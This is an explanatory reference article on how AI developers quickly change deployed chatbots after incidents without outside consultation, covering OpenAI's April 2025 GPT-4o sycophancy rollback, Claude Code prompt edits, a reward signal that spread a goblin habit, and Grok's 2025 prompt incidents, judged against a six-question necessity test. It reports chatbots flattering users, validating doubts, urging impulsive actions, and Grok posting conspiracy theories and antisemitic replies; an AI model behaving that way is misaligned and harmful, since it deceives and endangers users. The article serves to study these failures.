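# Rapid changes to deployed AI behavior after incidents, made without consultation

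## How the behavior of a deployed AI system is changed, and what consultation would mean

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with the instructions, filters and product settings through which the public uses it. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The developer keeps control of the system after release because the model runs on machines the developer manages, and one edit there can reach every user. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, cites OpenAI's count of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026.

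When a system misbehaves in public, developers often change it quickly. Since 2023 they have withdrawn an update that flattered users, rewritten a chatbot's instructions, restricted companion apps and suspended a whole model. These are fast unilateral changes, which the developer decides on alone and makes within hours or weeks of an incident. Consultation means asking people outside the company for their views before settling a change, while those views can still alter it. Two questions apply to each case: whether the unilateral fix was necessary, and what disclosure and later review the developer owed its users.

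### From a prompt edit to a new rulebook

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training, the later stage of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of good answers. It then writes its own answers, and a mix of reward signals scores them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Changing the mix of signals changes the model's character, though nobody can predict exactly how.

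A developer can change several parts of a deployed AI system without training anything. It can edit the system prompt, which is the standing instructions placed before every conversation. It can adjust a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can change the routing, which sends some messages to a different model from the one the user chose or expects. It can also switch off a feature, or do a rollback, which replaces the current version with a saved earlier one, called a snapshot.

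| Change | Time to take effect | Precision | Undoing it | Can users see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Aims at one habit, applies to every conversation | Delete the line | Only if the developer publishes the prompt |
| Add or tighten a classifier | Hours for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Aims at a topic, catches harmless messages too | Loosen the threshold | As a refusal, often without a reason |
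| Reroute messages | Hours to days if the second model is already running | Selected messages, but the whole answer changes | Remove the rule | Only if the screen names the model |
| Switch a feature off | Hours to days | Ends good and bad uses alike | Switch it on again | Yes, to those who used it |
| Roll back to a snapshot | About a day | Removes everything newer than the snapshot | Reinstall the newer version | Many notice; few know why without an announcement |
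| Retrain | Weeks to months | Effects can spread beyond the target | Retrain again or roll back | Through release notes, if they give detail |
| Rewrite the published rules | Weeks to months, with behavior following later | As precise as the wording | Publish another version | Yes, the text is public |

The times for classifiers, routing and features are estimates from how those tools work. For the other rows there are dated examples.

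OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025 after an update made its model GPT-4o flattering. It edited the system prompt late on a Sunday and began a rollback on the Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Retraining takes longer. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

Editing the prompt is the fastest way to change a deployed system's behavior, but the effects are hard to confine. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped the length of the assistant's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.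 On one test, the new line lowered two models' scores by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt, which will make these edits somewhat slower.

OpenAI used three methods to change a harmless habit in its models, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples containing the creatures. A new model, GPT-5.5, had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress the habit there.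 Most users of most chatbots cannot see the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that this line became public because OpenAI had posted the Codex prompt on a code-sharing site.

The goblin case also shows that retraining can change behavior outside the context it was meant for. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The analysis is OpenAI's own and the fault was trivial, but nothing in the mechanism limits it to trivial faults.

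Rewriting the published rules changes behavior least in the short run. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves it; the text usually describes behavior the company is aiming for up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI reorganized the document on October 29, 2026, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. A company that responds to an incident with new rules has therefore changed its stated aim, but users may wait months for the behavior to change.

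### One complaint, three repairs

Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot company that its assistant encouraged her through the sixth day of a water-only fast and urged her to try for nine days. Staff test the assistant and get the same encouragement. This example is invented, including the numbers that follow.

The quickest repair is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to encourage fasting. Within an hour, the model stops encouraging it. But the line also affects other users. A Muslim user planning meals for Ramadan now gets a warning about eating disorders, and a patient asking how long to go without food before an operation gets a vague answer when a clear one matters. The company can reword the line, but it will then have to find out what the new wording does.

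A classifier blocks conversations about dangerous fasting without changing the main model, but because these conversations are rare, it can block far more harmless messages than dangerous ones. Suppose the assistant handles 100 million messages a day, of which 1,000 concern dangerous fasts, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging one in every thousand of the rest. It blocks 950 dangerous messages and about 100,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless messages but miss more dangerous ones. If the woman comes back on day seven feeling faint, she may get a stock refusal when she needs to be told to see a doctor.

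The company can also roll back to last month's snapshot, which did not cheer users on. But a rollback removes the whole update, including any improvements. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, for example, had bundled changes meant to make better use of memory, user feedback and fresher data. In the invented case, the rollback also brings back the older version's faults, including a tendency to get drug doses wrong that the update had fixed. Whether the rollback is safer depends on how many people ask about doses and how many ask about fasts, which the company may not know on a Sunday night.

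### Who could be asked, and how long it takes

Users are the easiest group to reach. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that a version of Claude set up as an interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. This was closer to research than consultation, because no decision depended on the answers and only account holders who accepted the invitation took part. But a developer that can hold 80,000 interviews in a week can also ask its users about a pending change in that time.

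Consulting a representative sample of the public takes longer. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked their concerns about AI over two weeks in June 2023. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond, and six participants joined a follow-up discussion with the company. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey from the polling firm YouGov that reached 51,993 Americans between November 1 and December 11, 2025. The results appeared on June 12, 2026, more than seven months after the survey began.

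Consultation also involves deciding what to do with the answers. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative chatbot replies to contentious requests. A model then ranked the same replies by the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Where they differed, researchers drafted changes and sent them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. This meets the definition of consultation because the answers could and did change the Model Spec, but the company chose the prompts, made the final decisions and never took the final proposals back to the participants. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further by training a language model to follow principles gathered from the public on an online deliberation platform.

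An outside expert who already works with the company could plausibly comment on a draft within a day or two, without any fieldwork, but this would bring in only a narrow range of views. Landemore makes the same criticism of the constitution, a statement of principles for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. She objects that a small internal team wrote it with advice from a handful of outsiders and the model itself, but without the tens of millions of people who use Claude. She proposes an AI-run global consultation that yields a draft within months, a slower online deliberation among people, and citizens' assemblies over several years. She designed this process to address what AI is for, and none of it would help with a faulty update.

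A regulator can take a telephone call the same day, but formal procedure is slower. The UK Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, for example, allows the government 12 weeks to respond to a consultation.

Two common practices, testing a change on some users and announcing it with an explanation, resemble consultation but fall short of it. Before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. They were reacting to its answers, and the company did not ask them whether they wanted a more agreeable chatbot. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026 and explained why in a message in the product. Users objected, and the company reversed the change five weeks later. Explaining a change and responding to objections are worthwhile, but these users gave their views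 only after the change had reached them.

Of these methods, only a call to an expert or a regulator can be done overnight. Developers can realistically consult the public only before a harmful incident, about standing rules for emergencies, or after it, about whether the fix should stay. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not consulting on retraining and rule changes, which take weeks anyway.

### Two senses of legitimacy

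A decision is legitimate when the people who must live with it, including those who would have chosen differently, have good reason to accept it as properly made. That reason can lie in the results (whether fewer people were harmed) or in the procedure (who took part and who could object).

A change can be sensible even when the way it was made is open to objection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek wrote in *The Internet's Titans Make a Power Grab* that Facebook, Google and other platforms had put the public under an "emergency constitution" by rewriting their rules on misinformation. She also called the moves "entirely prudent" as a matter of public health. AI developers face the procedural objection even when nothing has gone wrong. A Lawfare essay on AI constitutions observes that, unlike legal constitutions, they do not come from a democratic process that signals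 consent. The public also seems wary. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

### The necessity test

Six questions serve as the yardstick for each unconsulted change in the cases that follow.

1. Was serious harm under way or imminent?
2. Did the change address it?
3. Would a smaller change have sufficed?
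4. Could the developer undo it, and did it have an end date?
5. Did the developer tell those affected promptly and accurately?
6. Did anyone review it afterwards with power to alter it?

The test was devised for this reference, and no law applies it to AI companies in this form. Its main source is Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, *Emergency powers*, which lets ministers make law by regulation without asking Parliament first. An emergency must have occurred, be under way or be about to occur, and the need must be urgent. Each measure must be necessary, suited to preventing or limiting the emergency or its effects, and proportionate to them. Ministers must begin the regulations by stating what the emergency is, and the regulations lapse after 30 days at the latest. Ministers must also put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations then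 lapse within seven days unless both Houses approve them, and the Houses can amend or end them.

The same Act requires ministers to consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland about measures that concern them, but lets ministers skip this if urgency makes it necessary. Those who act without consulting get powers that expire soon and are promptly reviewed. Question 3 also draws on official guidance from Ready Scotland, which treats emergency powers as a last resort with a presumption against their use, and on *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2020), an article about proportionality in platforms' rules, which means weighing a restriction against what it protects. The accuracy requirement in question 5 is an addition, made because a prompt but misleading notice leaves users less able to object than no notice would.

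The comparison between a company and a government is only a loose one. Users can leave a chatbot more easily than citizens can leave a country, and a developer does not answer to a parliament. The Act also concerns threats to a nation or region, so question 1 sets a lower threshold than the Act does. The six answers don't add up to a score, because questions 1 to 3 concern whether a fix was necessary, and a company can do well on those and badly on the rest.

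The invented prompt line about fasting would be judged that way. Six days without food can make a person gravely ill, and the line stopped the system from encouraging the fast while changing less of its behavior than a rollback would have. It could also be deleted in seconds. But it had no end date, the company didn't tell the woman or the patient awaiting an operation about it, and only the people who wrote it could review it.

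## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. More is known about this fast unilateral change than about most, because OpenAI published a postmortem explaining what went wrong, why, and what would change, and journalists later interviewed people who had worked on the update.

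### From rollout to postmortem

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. Complaints started right away. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

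OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that free users had the earlier version back and that paying subscribers would follow, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day and a long postmortem on Friday, May 2.

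The update was fully deployed for about two days before the first repair and four before the last. According to OpenAI's April 29 statement, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a fault that lasted one weekend could reach many people.

### How the update came to flatter

In its short statement, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

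An invented example shows how training can favor flattery even if no one intends it. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a gushing one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the gushing one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9, because people enjoy praise. If the thumbs signal carries a tenth of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it carries four tenths, the gushing answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The scores are equal at one third. A small change in the weights makes little visible difference unless it crosses that point, where it reverses which answer the training favors. The training then repeats that preference over a huge number of conversations.

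OpenAI has not published its real weights. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams met in an improvised war room on the Monday, analyzed the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If one signal was too strong, OpenAI could turn it down. If several changes were harmless alone but harmful together, OpenAI's normal procedure of testing each one separately would miss the next such fault too, and only tests of the combined model could catch it.

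### Why the tests passed it

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm done by malicious users, but a flattering model is more likely to harm well-meaning users who believe it. Testing for sycophancy was feasible at the time, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

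OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their behavior with that of users on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test was partly circular because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings in both training and grading the model, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to score well.

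Before each release, OpenAI has people try the model by hand, which it informally calls "vibe checks". In its postmortem, the company wrote that some of these testers had found the model slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But the employees who spoke to the Times said that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

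Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion stayed in the messaging channel and never entered the formal test results. But OpenAI's account suggests that managers discounted a vague unease, while the employees' account suggests that they discounted a correct diagnosis from the team responsible for making it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable numbers, went with the numbers, and later said this was the wrong decision.

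OpenAI faced no emergency on April 24 and could have held the update back for a month. That would have delayed some improvements in memory and problem-solving, but it would have left time to ask outsiders about the testers' worry. By Sunday night it was too late to do so.

### What users would have answered

Asking users might not have helped, because those who tried the flattering update in OpenAI's A/B test liked it better than the previous model. Experiments published since then suggest that people tend to prefer models that flatter them.

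Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI system over eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and half got one that disapproved. Those given the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

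This design compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. Participants may therefore have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging system more often praised the objectivity of its advice.

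The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, with those in the AI groups discussing personal matters with their assigned system every other day. By the end, users of the sycophantic system reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but users could not have reported it by pressing a thumbs-up button after a pleasant chat, so an A/B test that counts those presses cannot detect it.

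Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned about 400 people in two studies to one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their system prompts. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the two openly sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference that a large company's A/B test would detect. The ordinary version was also far from neutral, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test.

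These results make consultation harder but not useless, because people's answers depend on what the developer asks. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness came up more often than any other value people wanted from AI. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, people said that emotional support and validation mattered more to them from friends and family than from an AI system. Users would probably have favored honesty if asked about the rule, such as whether ChatGPT should tell people when their plan is bad, but they would have favored flattery if asked which of two replies to their own message they preferred.

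It also matters whether the person judging a reply is the one being praised. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. The strangers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of them on average. Strangers have nothing to gain from a flattering answer to somebody else, so OpenAI's collective alignment exercise, whose participants ranked replies to requests that were not their own, was a better guide than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, despite its other limits.

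Some users who valued ChatGPT's validation were not mistaken about their own interests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes reactions from people who described it as accessible emotional support and from others who connected it to principles of psychotherapy. The people who complained loudest in April were not a representative sample of users. OpenAI overrode its testers when it released the update, and it overrode one group of users when it reversed it. The stronger case for the reversal is the harm that flattery can do, since a count of satisfied and dissatisfied users might have favored keeping the update.

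### The version that came back

In its April 29 statement, OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Altman was blunter on X, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, so his criticism covered more than the update OpenAI had just withdrawn.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself one of the sycophantic updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Warning signs had also appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI still made GG the default again, and did not replace it with a markedly less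 validating model until it released GPT-5 in August. That release led to a separate dispute over the removal of GPT-4o.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count does not separate one version from another, so it cannot measure the harm done in the four days of the April update. It also does not establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis. But the reporters describe a pattern that continued through the spring and summer, long after the rollback, so GG, the restored version, was "more balanced" only in comparison with HH.

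The investigation also describes a motive that the postmortem mentions only in passing. By April, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. A company spokeswoman defended its use, saying that people come back to things that are useful. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then, OpenAI had promised to block launches over behavioral faults even when A/B tests looked good. Outsiders cannot check how often it has done so, because a blocked launch leaves no public record.

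### What the release notes disclosed

OpenAI made another checkable promise on May 2: to announce every update to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not, and to explain each update's known limitations.

The promise addressed a real failing in how OpenAI had described the update. In the April 25 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, the company wrote that it had made "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's responses, making the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Readers could not tell from this that user ratings had gained influence over the training, or that the people who tested the model by hand had doubts. OpenAI may have believed its description, since it expected a small update and had no test that would have shown otherwise. In an August 2024 entry, it had admitted that it could not say exactly how an update changed the model's answers because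 measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. But by April 2025 it had its testers' impressions and could have reported them in a sentence.

Since then OpenAI has announced some very small changes. On May 12, 2025, it recorded an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that made the model more likely to use its image tool when asked for a picture. On January 22, 2026, it recorded another prompt edit, which made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The Sunday-night edit of April 2025 mattered far more than either but has no entry of its own. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant's tone again in February 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that Altman said it was not a huge change. His comment is consistent with an intention to announce subtle updates too.

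Other entries in the release notes explain too little. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after the postmortem, OpenAI announced in a single sentence that it was rolling back an o4-mini snapshot. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, and its automated monitoring had then detected an increase in "content flags". Catching the fault with its own tools was an improvement on April, but OpenAI did not explain what a content flag was, so readers could not tell whether the model had been producing something dangerous or a filter had become oversensitive. The release notes contain no entry for the original deployment, and people who used o4-mini that week learned of the change only when OpenAI reversed it.

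The next case took longer to become public. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends working on a problem before it answers, in the Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want the model to take more care. OpenAI explained the changes on February 4, when it restored the Extended setting, 25 days after the error. Users whose answers got worse in the meantime had no notice of the change and might reasonably have blamed their own questions. Like the April update, the deliberate part of the change was based on an inference from what users seemed to like.

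OpenAI has not consistently kept its promise about known limitations. It listed limitations for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode, including occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling advertisements. It listed none for four updates to the tone or style of answers between February and May 2026, although the problem in April 2025 was a change of tone.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI addressed sycophancy again by updating GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers and, in its words, "reduce overly flattering language". According to the company's notice, as copied in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* by the product-announcement aggregator Releasebot, the update applied to free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, and people who had not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

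That is more exact than anything OpenAI published in April 2025, but it leaves out the reasons. The company did not explain how flattering the model had been, how it had measured this, or whether the main Plus and Pro model had the same habit. The two groups may simply use different models. According to an October 7 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate list of product changes, Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol, so perhaps only Luna was too flattering. The October 29 entries in that list cover larger usage allowances but not the flattery change, so a user who followed only that list would have missed it.

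### Judging the two repairs

OpenAI made two unconsulted repairs in April 2025, the prompt edit and the rollback, and the necessity test gives them different results.

The question of whether serious harm was under way is the same for both. On that Sunday OpenAI had mockery, complaints and the strange emails from March, but it had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, the company analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, about 350,000 of April's 500 million weekly users would have shown such signs. This figure is rough because the rate comes from a later period and another model, but a system that validates doubts and urges impulsive action is dangerous to people in that state. OpenAI had good reason to treat serious harm as imminent,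 even though it had not documented any.

The prompt edit was a proportionate first response because it was the smallest repair available and took effect the same night. OpenAI wrote that the edit was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. It gave no measurements, but experiments make some effect plausible. When Naveed and Fain used a system prompt to tell a later OpenAI model to put accuracy before agreement, its share of correct answers under user pressure rose from 59.6% to 81.9%. Waiting to consult anyone would have prolonged the fault, and the company could delete the added line in minutes.

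Disclosure of the edit was weaker. OpenAI's formal account came five days later, in the postmortem, and did not include the wording or say whether the company had removed the line once the rollback was complete. A temporary instruction with no announced end can stay in place for months and keep affecting conversations after people have forgotten why it was added.

The rollback needs more justification than the prompt edit because it removed the update's improvements to memory and problem-solving along with the flattery. OpenAI could have kept the new version, relied on the edited prompt and retrained the model over the following weeks. That would have been a smaller change but a riskier one, since the company judged that the prompt had fixed much of the problem but not all of it. Users had also had the update for only four days, so few can have lost something they depended on. Given what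 OpenAI knew, restoring the earlier version was reasonable, even without any extra leeway that a return to a previous version may deserve.

The rollback did too little. OpenAI removed the worst of the sycophancy but kept GG, a version that Altman had in effect called too sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics and coding. Both reducing sycophancy and keeping those gains had real value, and choosing between them was not as urgent as the Sunday-night edit. After Tuesday, with the worst version gone, the company had weeks to ask clinicians, researchers or users whether GG was safe enough to remain the default. It could also have gone back further at any point during that time.

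OpenAI told users about the rollback within a day of starting it. In its May 2 explanation, the company was unusually candid about the testers it had overruled but less candid about the version it had restored, which journalists took seven months to describe in detail. No one outside the company had the power to review either fix or order a different one.

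## Grok's instruction changes in 2025 and its image limits in 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People use it through an app and through @grok, an account on Musk's social network X that replies in public, so a bad answer can reach everyone reading a thread. xAI blamed each of Grok's three main faults of 2025 on written instructions, whereas OpenAI had traced GPT-4o's flattery to training. In January 2026 xAI faced a different problem, when people used Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed.

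### Two edits that nobody had approved

Because xAI did not hide Grok's system prompt, X users were able to find a line in it in February 2025 that told Grok to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. In Babuschkin's view, the system was "working as it should". Openness did expose the line, but only after it had begun to shape Grok's answers. Requiring a second person at xAI to review the change could have stopped it earlier.

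Deleting the line may not have restored Grok's earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The answers could have changed because xAI retrained the model or because Grok's searches found different sources. When someone asked xAI to be open about its other means of control too, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

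At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the @grok account. Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before blaming an "unauthorized modification".

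The company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Babuschkin had described the same lack of review in February.

xAI did not reveal the wording of the May edit or who had made it, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. The missing text mattered, because on May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suspected a side effect of the same edit, which had reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream accounts. That report came from Grok's own description of its prompt, which it could have made up, and outsiders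 had no original to compare it with.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that on June 21 he asked X users to post "divisive facts" for Grok's training. On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt over that holiday weekend. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

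xAI's account of what followed concerns a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, it updated code that runs before a post reaches the model. The update unintentionally brought a set of retired instructions back into use. Grok went on to praise Hitler, call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic replies, in some cases without any provocation, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. in California, when xAI stopped the account from replying.

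xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and checking whether the fault persisted. They blamed three instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained. xAI concluded that together the instructions made Grok favor engagement over its core values and reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

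Matching a user's tone is often harmless, but in a thread full of antisemitism it produces more antisemitism. In one harmless exchange from *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of Grok's conversations on X, a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back and correctly explained what heat does to muscle proteins.

Ablation can also miss a cause. If either of two lines in a prompt is enough to trigger hateful replies, removing one at a time won't stop the replies, and the effect will only show when both are removed together. xAI mentioned "multiple ablations and experiments", which may have included removing lines in combination, but it did not publish the results.

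On the night of July 11 to 12, xAI apologized in a thread on X. The company said it had removed the retired code and restructured the system to prevent further abuse, and that it would publish the new prompt.

### Whose fault the posts were

Musk had already written on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on the people who had manipulated it. xAI's analysis partly supports this, since an instruction to adopt the tone of a post makes a bot easier to lead. But xAI had written that instruction, and manipulation cannot explain replies that nobody had provoked.

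The two explanations also call for different repairs. If Grok is too compliant because of its training, deleting three lines leaves that weakness for others to exploit. In a thread reproduced on the Dutch page *groks instructies*, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of the update that triggered the incident, but it doesn't explain why the model responded as it did. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. The software developer Simon Willison quoted his comment on his blog, adding that even if the prompt had unlocked the behavior, the result suggested that xAI's safety work was looser than its competitors'. Neither had tested this by running the July instructions on other models, and xAI published no test that would answer the question.

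### Deleting a line and writing a new one

By the time xAI apologized, it had also begun to rewrite Grok's instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces a week of changes to the "Ask Grok" function's prompt, using GitHub's dated record of every edit.

| July 2025 | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims | |
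| 12 | | "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 | A passage on dry humor that also allowed vulgarity | An instruction to rely on "independent analysis", not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok |

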